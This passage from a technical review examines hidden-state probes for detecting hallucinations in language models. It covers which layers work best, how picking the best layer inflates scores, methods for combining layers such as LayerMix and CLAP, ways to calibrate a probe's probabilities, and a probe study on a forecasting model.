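*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) uses linear probes to remove doubtful claims from training data. Each probe reads the last token of a claim and predicts whether a reference document supports that claim. The probes' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, peaks in the "early-middle layers".

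In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) had a small separate model read answers that other models had written from a source document. At each layer, they measured how well this model's attention to the document separated faithful answers from hallucinated ones. They say the best layers are at 18% to 86% of the depth, although in their single-task results the best layer is as early as 12%.

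The table lists all the results, with models and peaks in matching order.

| Study | Target | Token read | Models | Peak (relative depth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | Model's own answer is correct | End of answer | Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B | 0.28, 0.43, 0.50 |
| Lee and colleagues | Supplied answer is true | End of answer | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38–0.44, 0.44–0.50, 0.64 |
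| Sadeghi and Becker | Supplied answer is true | End of answer | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B | 0.44, 0.50, 0.50 |
| *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* | Document supports the claim | End of claim | Three 7B models | "Early-middle" |
| Aiersilan | Supplied answer is true | End of answer | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41–0.53, 0.44–0.56, 0.68–0.71 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Added "True" or "False" fits the model's answer | The added word | Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.50, 0.54, 0.56 |
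| Sadeghi and Becker | Model can answer the question | End of question | Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50, 0.56, 0.88 |
| Hong and colleagues | Prompt contains false information | End of prompt | Six models, 1.5B–70B | Middle to late |
| Singh and colleagues | Answer is faithful to its source | Attention, not a hidden state | Five models, 0.5B–9B | 0.12–0.86 |

The ranges for Lee and colleagues cover three datasets. On TruthfulQA, the best layers were 14 in Llama, 16 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen. On the other two datasets, they were 12 or 13 in Llama, 14 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen.

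Aiersilan's ranges are for the linear probe on three datasets. For Llama on TruthfulQA, the best block was 13 for the linear probe and 14 for a small neural network. The table leaves out Aiersilan's synthetic dataset, where many layers have an AUROC near 1 and the "best" one in Llama was the last. Papers number layers differently, some starting from 0, so a one-layer difference between papers may reflect only the numbering.

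The low figure of 0.28 is especially uncertain because Bhandari and colleagues tested no layer below 10. This leaves out the first 28% of Qwen2.5-3B and more than a third of the other two models. Layer 10 was the best layer for Qwen's end-of-answer probe, so the true peak may be earlier.

### What moves the peak

Most hidden-state probes in the table are most accurate between 0.4 and 0.6 of the model's depth. Some of the remaining variation comes from differences between models. In two studies with different data, probes on Qwen2.5-7B peak late, at 0.64 to 0.71, while probes on Llama-3.1-8B peak at 0.38 to 0.53 when the target is a supplied answer. Probes on Qwen3.5-9B peak at 0.50, so the late peak doesn't hold for all Qwen models.

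The best layer also depends on the type of probe. On the same hidden states from Qwen2.5-3B, with the same labels, Bhandari and colleagues' neural network did best at layer 20 and LDA at layer 11. In Llama-3.2-3B, the mean-difference probe did best at layer 26 of 28, but its validation AUROC there was only 0.552, so that peak could easily be noise.

Sadeghi and Becker's two sets of probes provide the best evidence on target and token position, because both sets use the same models and method. Llama's AUROC for true answers falls by 0.023 between its peak and a depth of 0.88, but its AUROC for answerable questions is highest at 0.88. Qwen's AUROC falls by 0.021 for true answers and 0.005 for answerable questions. Only Gemma's falls by the same amount for both targets, 0.022.

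Hong and colleagues also probed the last token before the answer, and they too found good performance in late layers. Late layers may therefore be more useful before an answer than after it. In both studies, however, the target changes along with the token. Predicting the same label from both tokens would separate the effect of token position from that of the target. Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probes predict another target, and a later section covers their layer sweep.

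The choice of metric could also shift a peak, because accuracy and F1 depend on a cut-off, while AUROC depends only on ranking. The probes in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* have no constant $b$, so their cut-off is always $w \cdot h = 0$. If the average hidden state moves from one layer to the next, F1 can change even when the ranking does not. There may be little to explain in this case, though, because the paper selects layer 15, close to the middle of these models, and its main text describes the best layers as "middle" rather than "early-middle".

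Singh and colleagues report a wide range of best layers, mostly because they measure attention rather than hidden states. Hidden states accumulate information from layer to layer, but each layer computes its attention afresh, so a useful attention pattern at layer 10 may not continue at layer 11. Their results are therefore a poor guide to choosing a layer for a hidden-state probe. In their 8-billion-parameter Llama, which has 32 layers, attention to the source was most informative at layer 4 for descriptions of structured data and at layer 26 for question answering. The best layer for question answering was at 67% to 86% of the depth in all five models. Singh and colleagues suggest that the conflict between the source and the model's memory is resolved late, but they don't test this.

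### Two explanations for the mid-layer peak

Bhandari and colleagues link the peak to factual recall, citing a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues of how language models retrieve facts. If a model retrieves facts about Paris in its middle layers, earlier hidden states contain little that could distinguish a false statement about Paris from a true one, so AUROC should rise through the layers where retrieval takes place. Bhandari and colleagues observed where the peak falls but did not test whether recall causes it.

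Sadeghi and Becker's steering tests give some indirect support to the idea that models settle most of the answer before the late layers. Within each model, they pushed hidden states along the mean difference by the same fraction of the hidden state's length at every depth. The effect on the model's preference for true answers was largest at a relative depth of 0.31 in Llama and 0.44 in Qwen and Gemma. By 0.63 it had fallen to between 8% and 20% of its maximum, even though probes could still read the signal there, with AUROCs of 0.948 to 0.961.

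Recall would at most account for the later part of the rise, though, because much of what separates true from false answers in these datasets is available early. AUROC for true answers is already 0.82 to 0.89 one eighth of the way through Llama's 32 layers. Lee and colleagues likewise found that a probe a quarter of the way through the network was within 0.020 of the best layer on both sets of dialogue replies, although the gap was 0.085 on TruthfulQA. A more direct test would compare facts the model knows with facts it does not, since only the known ones should show a rise due to recall.

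The other explanation is for the decline in accuracy after the peak. The model turns its final hidden state into probabilities for the next token, so the late layers should increasingly represent whatever helps predict that token. After a complete answer, the next token may be a line break whether the answer is true or false, so training does little to preserve information about truth in the late layers. Before an answer, the next token is the start of the answer, so information about the answer remains useful.

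This would explain why Sadeghi and Becker's answerability curves hardly fall in Llama and Qwen, but not why they fall in Gemma. It also fits Hong and colleagues' finding that false information in the prompt lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the CounterFact dataset from 58% to 10%, so their label is closely related to the answer the model is about to give.

Sentiment steering is also consistent with this account. In Llama and Qwen, steering with the mean difference had its largest effect at the deepest layer Sadeghi and Becker tested. They measured the effect by comparing the probabilities of positive and negative words as the next token, which steering in a late layer can change directly. In Gemma, the effect was largest halfway through the network.

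Some of the decline in the final layers may come from overfitting instead. In Lee and colleagues' tests on instruction-tuned models, a stronger regularization penalty narrowed the gap between the last layer and the best one from 0.046 to 0.036.

### How choosing the best layer inflates the score

Testing every layer and reporting the highest score usually overstates performance, because chance tends to inflate the best layer's score on the test data.

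Suppose a model has 32 layers, and a probe at any of them has a true AUROC of 0.91. With a test set of 80 items, each measured AUROC has a standard error $s$ of roughly 0.03. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 0.97. In practice, neighbouring layers contain similar information, so their errors are correlated. If every pair of layers has a correlation of $\rho$ and the errors are roughly normal, the expected inflation is

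$$2.07\,s\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where 2.07 is the average maximum of 32 independent standard normal values. With $\rho=0.9$, the inflation is 0.02, and the researcher reports 0.93.

Aiersilan's test sets are about this size, and Aiersilan appears to have chosen the best layer by its score on the test items. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed block per model instead would lower AUROC by at most 0.02. Choosing the layer on the test items could produce a difference that large by itself, so the real reduction may be close to zero.

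Chance also affects which layer scores highest. When the curve is nearly flat, a small error can move the peak by several layers, so small differences in the table of peaks are not worth explaining. For all three targets and all three models, Sadeghi and Becker's 95% intervals for the layer at depth 0.44 overlap those for the best layer.

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer in advance, as Sadeghi and Becker did. Another is to choose it on separate validation data, as Bhandari and colleagues did. When labels are scarce, nested cross-validation makes better use of them. The researcher sets aside one part of the data, chooses the layer by cross-validation on the rest, and tests the resulting probe on the part set aside, then repeats this with each part in turn. When Lee and colleagues reran their experiments with a stricter version of this procedure, their estimates changed by at most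 0.010.

### LayerMix: averaging several good layers

Lee and colleagues' method, LayerMix, avoids having to know the best layer in advance. It has three steps:

1. Score every layer by the average AUROC of a logistic regression with a strong penalty, using five-fold cross-validation within the training data.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest average scores.
3. Train a new probe on all the training data for each of these layers. For a new text, average the five probabilities:

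$$p=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}p_\ell$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of five layers and $p_\ell$ is the probability from the probe at layer $\ell$. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, the method selected layers 17 to 21, which all scored above 0.93. Selecting and training the probes takes about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples. At inference, a single pass through the model produces all five hidden states.

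The following AUROCs are averages over three models and three datasets of supplied answers.

| Layers used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One quarter of the way through | 0.910 |
| A random layer | 0.918 |
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.934 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Average over all layers | 0.944 |
| Best single layer, chosen afterwards | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.954 |

The last layer is no better than a layer picked at random. The middle layer is a good default when there are too few labels to compare layers. LayerMix improves on the middle layer by 0.013, which Lee and colleagues equate to 15% to 20% fewer false alarms when the detector catches 90% of hallucinations.

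LayerMix's advantage over the best single layer is only 0.002. Although this difference is statistically significant in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, it is smaller than the change of up to 0.010 in the nested cross-validation check. LayerMix's main benefit is that it matches the best layer without using test data to find it. Across 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, it matched or beat the best single layer in 72 of 75 comparisons.

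Averaging adds little because the five probes make similar errors. If each probe's error has variance $v$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$v\,\frac{1+4\rho}{5}$$

With $\rho=0.9$, this is $0.92v$, a reduction of just 8%. The number of layers also matters little, since averaging three or ten gave the same AUROC of 0.952.

Selecting layers by probe performance matters more. Lee and colleagues also ranked layers by the gap between the class averages, measured in standard deviations. The top-ranked layers were scattered through the network, and averaging the top five gave 0.943, barely more than the middle layer alone.

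Joining hidden states from several layers into one long vector worked much worse. A single probe on the joined states from one quarter, one half and three quarters of the depth had an AUROC of 0.870, lower than a probe on any one of those layers. The joined vector has about 12,000 entries, many more than the number of training answers in the smaller datasets, so overfitting is a likely cause.

### CLAP: learning how to combine layers

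Cross-layer attention probing (CLAP), which Suresh and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns how to combine layers by treating their hidden states as a sequence. CLAP first applies a learned projection to each layer's hidden state and marks the layer's position in the network. A small transformer with two blocks then combines information from all the layers into one summary vector, which a classifier turns into a score. An additional training term draws examples with the same label closer together. CLAP can give a layer more weight for one text than for another, while LayerMix always averages its five selected layers with equal weight.

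Lee and colleagues ran the official CLAP code on their own stored hidden states. CLAP's average AUROC was 0.928, compared with 0.954 for LayerMix and 0.941 for the single middle layer. LayerMix was ahead in all nine combinations.

The comparison is slightly uneven because Lee and colleagues tested CLAP with three-fold cross-validation and LayerMix with five-fold, so CLAP trained on 67% of the data each time and LayerMix on 80%. They also note that CLAP was designed for answers a model generates itself, not for supplied ones.

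| Dataset | Examples | CLAP | LayerMix | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 4,135 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.046 |
| FaithDial | 5,848 | 0.935 | 0.957 | 0.022 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.009 |

The gap is smaller on larger datasets, which suggests CLAP needs more labels to learn its many weights. The three datasets also differ in other ways, so they can't establish this. A better test would train both methods on increasing portions of one dataset. With only a few thousand labelled answers, LayerMix is the better choice, and a single middle layer is nearly as good.

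## Turning a probe's score into a calibrated probability

A probe at a well-chosen layer can rank answers well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. This matters when people act on those probabilities, for instance by sending every answer below 0.6 to a human reviewer. The usual training loss favors calibrated outputs, but limited data or a change in the share of correct answers can make them miscalibrated.

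### Why cross-entropy favours true frequencies

Suppose many answers share the same hidden state, and a fraction $q$ of them are correct. If a probe gives all of them the probability $p$, the average cross-entropy is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this expression is $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$, which is zero only at $p=q$. With $q=0.7$, the average loss is 0.611 at $p=0.7$ and 0.765 at $p=0.9$, so exaggerating confidence increases it. Statisticians call a loss strictly proper if its average is lowest only at $p=q$. The Brier score is also strictly proper, since its average, $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, is lowest only there. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, that with unlimited data and no restriction on the probe's form, a strictly proper loss leads to a probe that outputs the true frequency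 for every hidden state.

A linear probe can fit only a limited set of functions, so it may not match all of these frequencies. But if the penalty doesn't apply to the constant $b$, minimizing cross-entropy makes the average predicted probability on the training data equal the share of correct answers there, even if the true relationship is not linear. The predictions may still be miscalibrated at particular levels of probability or on new data.

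### Why limited data makes a probe overconfident

With limited data, the fitted weights are usually too large, which makes every score more extreme, and point in a slightly wrong direction, which adds noise to every score. Suppose the entries of the hidden state are independent standard normal variables and the ideal weight vector has length 2. If the fitted vector is 25% longer and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 0.9, only about 80% of the answers to which the probe assigns a probability of 0.90 are correct.

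Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression without a penalty is overconfident even in near-ideal conditions. They assumed normally distributed inputs, labels that follow a logistic model, and many more examples than dimensions. Under these assumptions, every predicted probability above 0.5 is too high and every one below 0.5 is too low. The error is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples.

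Bhandari and colleagues had 280 to 600 examples per dimension, so by that rule their probes should be only very slightly overconfident, although they fitted LDA rather than logistic regression. The TruthfulQA training sets of Lee and colleagues have fewer examples than dimensions, so a probe trained on them without a penalty gives outputs that move towards 0 or 1.

An L2 penalty shrinks a probe's weights, and Bai and colleagues note that this generally reduces the calibration error. They add that the best penalty for accuracy may not be the best for calibration. A very strong penalty makes the probe underconfident, because it pulls every output towards the overall share of correct answers.

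More flexible probes can fit more chance patterns, so they are at greater risk of overconfidence, though this doesn't always happen. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares six confidence signals. A small neural network on the hidden states had the lowest ECE before any correction. A linear probe had the best Brier score both before and after correction.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

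After training a probe, a researcher can correct its probabilities by fitting a simple function to its scores. This requires labelled answers not used in training, because an overfitted probe looks much better on its own training data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sensibly splits the held-out medical questions in two, fits the correction on one half and measures ECE on the other.

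Write $z=w\cdot h+b$ for the probe's score before the S-shaped function. The three usual methods are these.

| Method | Corrected probability | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\sigma(z/T)$, with $T>0$ | None |
| Platt scaling | $\sigma(az+c)$ | None if $a>0$ |
| Isotonic regression | Any function of $z$ that never decreases | Can change it by creating ties |

Temperature scaling divides the probe's score by a single fitted number, $T$. At $T=2$, a score of 2.2 becomes 1.1, and the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75. A probability of 0.5 stays the same at any temperature, and no other probability can cross it. The method therefore suits a probe whose probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, but not one whose probabilities are all too high.

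Platt scaling adds a constant, so it can shift all the probabilities up or down. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, temperature scaling is the special case without that constant. If the fitted $a$ is negative, Platt scaling reverses the ranking, so an AUROC of 0.4 becomes 0.6. This should happen only when the probe ranks the new answers worse than chance.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much the constant in Platt scaling can matter, although it corrects stated confidence rather than a probe's score. On the ARC science questions, Gemma3-1B's confidence had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling lowered this to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030. Several of the small models were nearly certain of their answers but hardly more accurate than chance. For such a model, temperature scaling can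 at best move every confidence close to 0.5, which is still too high if only a quarter of the answers are right.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the answers by score, starts from their labels (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and averages neighbours wherever a value is lower than the one before it. The five answers from the AUROC example at the start have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, with labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The third label is lower than the second, so both become 0.5, and the corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

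The AUROC on these five answers rises from 0.83 to 0.92 because the one misordered pair is now a tie and counts as half. The gain comes from using the labels and may not carry over to new answers, where merging two scores can just as easily remove a real difference. In *Provable Limits*, isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one, while Platt scaling kept them all. With five levels, a user has few cut-offs to choose from. Isotonic regression also needs more data than the other two methods, so Platt scaling is the safer choice with a few hundred labels.

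### What ECE leaves out

Suppose 37% of answers are correct and a probe gives every answer a probability of 0.37. Its ECE is 0, its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is $0.37\times0.63=0.233$.

Recalibration can give almost any score a low ECE. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) tests several confidence scores for language models that answer questions about another model's hidden states. With a random split of the data, four correction methods, including the three above, brought the ECE of almost every score close to zero, even for the least informative ones. After correction, the scores could be distinguished only by their AUROC. Calibration was harder when the test questions concerned secret words absent from the data used to fit the correction, because some words are more difficult than others.

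ECE also depends on the size of the test set. A perfectly calibrated probe whose predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 will have a measured ECE of about 0.07 on 200 answers split into ten bins of 20, because the accuracy in each bin will differ by chance from the average prediction. A probe that gives all 200 answers 0.5 has only one bin, with much less sampling error, so its ECE will be about 0.03. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that always predicting the overall rate can beat the true probabilities on ECE and on other known calibration measures. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) finds that the bias in ECE is worst for models that are already well calibrated. The difference between an ECE of 0.02 and one of 0.04 on a few hundred answers is therefore weak evidence that one probe is better calibrated.

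### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The Brier score avoids these traps because it also rewards a probe for telling answers apart. Let $\bar y$ be the overall share of correct answers. If all predictions in a bin are equal, the score splits exactly into

$$\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(b)-\text{acc}(b)\bigr)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(b)-\bar y\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

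Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is high when accuracy differs widely between bins, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the data, not on the probe.

In the earlier ECE example, ten predictions of 0.8 had six correct answers and ten predictions of 0.3 had three. Reliability is 0.020, resolution 0.0225 and uncertainty 0.2475, which gives a Brier score of 0.245. Changing the 0.8 predictions to 0.6 would reduce the reliability term to zero and lower the Brier score to 0.225. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) recommends reporting this kind of improvement as a percentage, here 8%, because it is easier to interpret than an ECE value.

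The uncertainty term also makes raw Brier scores hard to compare between datasets. Qwen3-14B answered 6.6% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly, so predicting 0.066 for every question would give a Brier score of 0.062. That looks far better than 0.233 but reflects no more skill.

The decomposition shows how plotting ECE by layer can mislead. Suppose 37% of answers are correct. A penalized probe at layer 2 finds no signal and gives every answer a probability of 0.37. A probe at layer 15 gives 0.8 to 40% of the answers, of which 70% are correct, and 0.1 to the rest, of which 15% are correct.

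| | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.233 |
| Layer 15 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.166 |

Layer 2 would look best by ECE alone. With a weaker penalty, its probe might instead overfit and have a very high ECE. When a probe is near chance, its ECE therefore depends more on the penalty than on the layer. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of multilingual models, avoids this problem by plotting ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together across layers.

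When comparing methods, a lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean a better ability to separate correct judgments from incorrect ones. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained linear probes to estimate whether a judging model had picked the better of two responses. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the probe for Llama 8B had an ECE of 0.119, against 0.188 for the judge's verbalized confidence. But the probe's AUROC was only 0.524, where 0.5 is chance, so its better calibration mainly reflected less overconfidence.

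### Correcting for a different share of correct answers

A probe trained on an even split of correct and incorrect answers gives the wrong probabilities wherever the share is different, and Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let $\pi$ be the share of correct answers in training and $\pi'$ the share in use:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A probe trained on an even split of correct and incorrect answers might output 0.70 in a setting where 37% of answers are correct. The odds for that output are 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. The odds of a correct answer were 1 in training and are 0.37/0.63, or 0.587, in the new setting. Multiplying 2.33 by 0.587 gives odds of 1.37, so the probe should report 0.58. Where only 6.6% of answers are correct, the same output should become 0.14.

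The correction adds the same amount, here −0.53, to every score $z$, so it changes only the constant $b$ and does not affect AUROC. Unlike temperature scaling, Platt scaling can learn this shift from labelled answers.

The estimate of the new share usually comes from a small labelled sample. With 100 labelled answers, an estimate of 37% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the actual share were 32% or 42%, the corrected probability would be 0.52 or 0.63 instead of 0.58.

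Using Bayes' rule here also assumes that correct answers look the same in training and in use, and that incorrect answers do too. This may be roughly true when the questions get harder but the topics stay similar. It probably isn't true when a probe trained on paired examples is applied to a model's own answers, because the incorrect answers are then of a different kind. Fixing the probabilities in that case requires new labels from the target setting.

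The judging probes of Radharapu and colleagues suggest how large the effect can be. For six judges, ECE was between 0.018 and 0.093 on new comparisons from the two collections the probes were trained on, and between 0.067 and 0.190 on RewardBench. RewardBench is nevertheless easier, with the judges right on about 86% of its comparisons on average, against 63% in the human-preference half of the training data. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probes as conservative. A probe trained on harder comparisons will give probabilities that are too low on easier ones, so a simple shift might remove much of the error.

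### Brier loss or cross-entropy

Cross-entropy and the Brier loss are both strictly proper, so they should lead to similar probes when there is plenty of data. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a probe gives a correct answer a probability of 0.001, the cross-entropy loss is 6.9, while the Brier loss is never more than 1. A few wrong labels can therefore affect a cross-entropy probe more.

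In October 2026, Subhnil and colleagues compared the losses on 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems by each of two Qwen3 models. Their probe is a small transformer rather than a linear model. It reads two layers at every step of the model's reasoning and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. No problem appeared in both the training and the test data.

| Model | Loss | AUROC | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
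|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Cross-entropy | 0.814 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-4B | Brier | 0.811 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B | Cross-entropy | 0.809 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-8B | Brier | 0.809 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

Subhnil and colleagues conclude that the experiment does not establish a difference between cross-entropy and the Brier loss. If anything, training with cross-entropy gave slightly better calibration on the smaller model, but ECE varied across the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.010 for the Brier loss.

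The probes were well calibrated, but 0.5 was still not a useful cut-off. About 83% of the 8B model's attempts were correct, so even a doubtful attempt was often more likely than not to be correct. The probe therefore gave a probability of at least 0.5 to 80% of the wrong attempts that were beyond recovery from the start. A user who wants to catch errors has to choose a cut-off suited to error detection.

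Radharapu and colleagues found that linear probes were usually better calibrated when trained with the Brier loss than with cross-entropy. They trained each probe on 4,000 verdicts and tested three judges on four datasets. On three of the datasets, the Brier loss gave a lower ECE in eight of nine comparisons. For Llama 70B on questions with objectively correct answers, ECE was 0.037 with the Brier loss and 0.150 with cross-entropy. On RewardBench, the fourth dataset, cross-entropy did better for all three judges.

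They used the probe's raw score $z$, clipped to between 0 and 1, as the probability, which may have put cross-entropy at a disadvantage. Clipping suits the Brier loss if training also used the raw score, but cross-entropy training normally passes the score through a sigmoid first. A raw score of 0 then corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a raw score of 1 to 0.73. Treating those scores as probabilities of 0 and 1 would make a well-calibrated probe look badly wrong. Many other scores would also become 1, which does little harm on an easy dataset such as RewardBench. Subhnil and colleagues' experiment is the better guide to the choice of loss, even though their probe is not linear.

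Without the S-shaped function, minimizing the Brier loss is ordinary linear regression on labels of 0 and 1. With no penalty and enough examples, this gives the same direction as LDA. The judging probes are therefore closely related to a covariance-adjusted probe. Radharapu and colleagues found that middle layers gave the best uncertainty estimates, and used layer 16 for the 8-billion-parameter judges (relative depth 0.5) and layer 32 for the 70-billion-parameter ones (relative depth 0.4).

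### How the model's own confidence changes across layers

The probability a language model gives to the next token is also a measure of its confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this output probability and a hidden-state probe as two separate predictors of whether an answer is correct. Either can be well calibrated when the other is not.

*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) studies how the model's own confidence forms. It uses the logit lens, which needs no training. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization to the last token's hidden state after some layer, then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

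They applied this to multiple-choice questions, mainly from MMLU. They grouped its 57 subjects into STEM, humanities, social science and other. The confidence is the probability of the most likely answer letter. At each layer they measured accuracy, ECE and maximum calibration error (MCE), which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. They tested Phi-2, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, which all have 32 layers, numbered here from 0 to 31.

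| Model | Accuracy rises | Calibration error rises | Calibration error falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 to 26 | 25 to 28 | 28 to 31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 to 17 | 25 to 28 | 28 to 31 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 to 24 | 24 to 28 | 28 to 31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24 to 27 | 25 to 27 | 28 to 31 |

Joshi and colleagues describe three phases: the model's answer stabilizes, its confidence becomes too high, and the last few layers then correct that confidence with little change in accuracy. The phases are clearest in Llama-3-8B, where accuracy levels off eight layers before calibration error starts to rise. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy and calibration error rise almost together, so the first two phases are hard to separate.

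In the early layers of Phi-2, accuracy is about 25%, which is chance with four options. If the model gives the options roughly equal probability there, its ECE will be close to zero for the same reason as the constant probe's. Low calibration error before the rise is therefore not evidence that the model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The fall in ECE in the last layers is more informative, because accuracy is by then well above chance.

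The pattern was also less clear outside MMLU. Accuracy tended to rise gradually or stay low on tests of grammar, everyday reasoning and film-review sentiment, and on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, so it was difficult to separate improvements in calibration from improvements in accuracy. The models were persistently underconfident on TruthfulQA.

Earlier research had traced confidence control to "entropy neurons" in the final layer, which change how widely the model spreads its probability without changing its top choice. These neurons write to directions that the unembedding matrix shrinks almost to zero. Joshi and colleagues tested the importance of these directions in Phi-2 by removing the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of the matrix's singular values. Accuracy hardly changed. ECE changed slightly and MCE somewhat more, sometimes up and sometimes down, so these directions seem to have only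 a secondary role in calibration.

They then looked for a direction in the hidden states that accounts for the correction. With $A_i$ for the hidden state after layer $i$ of Phi-2, they averaged the last three updates after scaling each to length 1:

$$\hat c=\frac13\sum_{i=29}^{31}\frac{A_i-A_{i-1}}{\lVert A_i-A_{i-1}\rVert}$$

Adding a small multiple of $\hat c$ to the hidden states lowered ECE and MCE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from the humanities questions also worked on the other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA. The direction was not aligned with the null space of the unembedding matrix, which suggests a different mechanism from that of entropy neurons.

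This is weaker evidence for a dedicated confidence control than it may appear. The direction is defined as the change the last layers already make, so adding it earlier may only bring that change forward. Similar directions gave no consistent improvement in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B, although the late correction appeared in all three. An appendix also describes the method differently, with linear probes identifying the direction.

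*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) finds that information about calibration is spread over many dimensions of the hidden states. It trains linear probes to predict the difference between the correct label and the model's probability. The predictions improved gradually as the probes used more of the main directions of variation in the hidden states, with no sign of levelling off. They were still weak, explaining at most 6% to 7% of the variation in that difference at later layers. A single direction may still be enough to change a model's confidence, even if predicting where that confidence is wrong takes many.

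Although the model corrects its own confidence in late layers, a late layer may not be best for a calibrated probe. The logit lens applies the same unembedding matrix at every layer, so if a layer makes the scores twice as large as they should be, the prediction is overconfident. A probe trained on that layer can correct this by learning weights half as large. Joshi and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 study of image models by Wang and Zhang, who trained linear probes at each layer and found the best calibration in the middle layers. They note that either the type of model or the use of trained probes could explain the difference.

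## Accuracy and calibration by layer in a forecasting model

In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues trained probes at every layer of a forecasting model and measured their ranking and calibration. They compared mean, attention and covariance pooling on the same hidden states. Attention and covariance pooling ranked forecasts about equally well, but covariance pooling gave much better calibrated probabilities. How far this advantage extends to other models is less certain.

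### The forecaster and its questions

The company Eternis trained Eternis-Forecaster 8B from Qwen3-8B using reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. The model has 36 layers. For each question, it outputs its reasoning, then a short answer, then a probability that the answer is correct.

The questions come from OpenForesight, a dataset described in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025). One language model used news articles to write questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Another model filtered the questions and removed hints. The training questions run to April 2025. The test questions cover May to August 2025 and come from different news outlets. Most prompts include passages from five news articles, all published at least a month before the question resolves.

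Under the scoring rule described in the prompt, a version of the Brier rule, overstating confidence lowers the score, but the model's stated confidence was still too high. Sarfati and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 296 questions at ten sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. Up to a temperature of about 1.6, accuracy stayed near 37% and average stated confidence near 50%. Over the full range of temperatures, the share of a question's answers that matched the most common one fell from 66% to 30%, but the model's confidence hardly responded to this growing disagreement.

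### A grid of 756 probes

Sarfati and colleagues trained 756 probes, one for each combination of 36 layers, three pooling methods and seven reading positions. The reading position determines how much text the probe pools. The shortest text stops where the reasoning begins, the next five include 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the model's output, and the longest runs to the end of the reasoning.

The training set has about 52,000 questions with one answer each, and a judging model supplied the labels. Sarfati and colleagues held out 10% of the questions and kept the version of each probe with the lowest cross-entropy on those questions. They then tested the probes on 302 new questions with ten answers each, or 3,020 answers in total.

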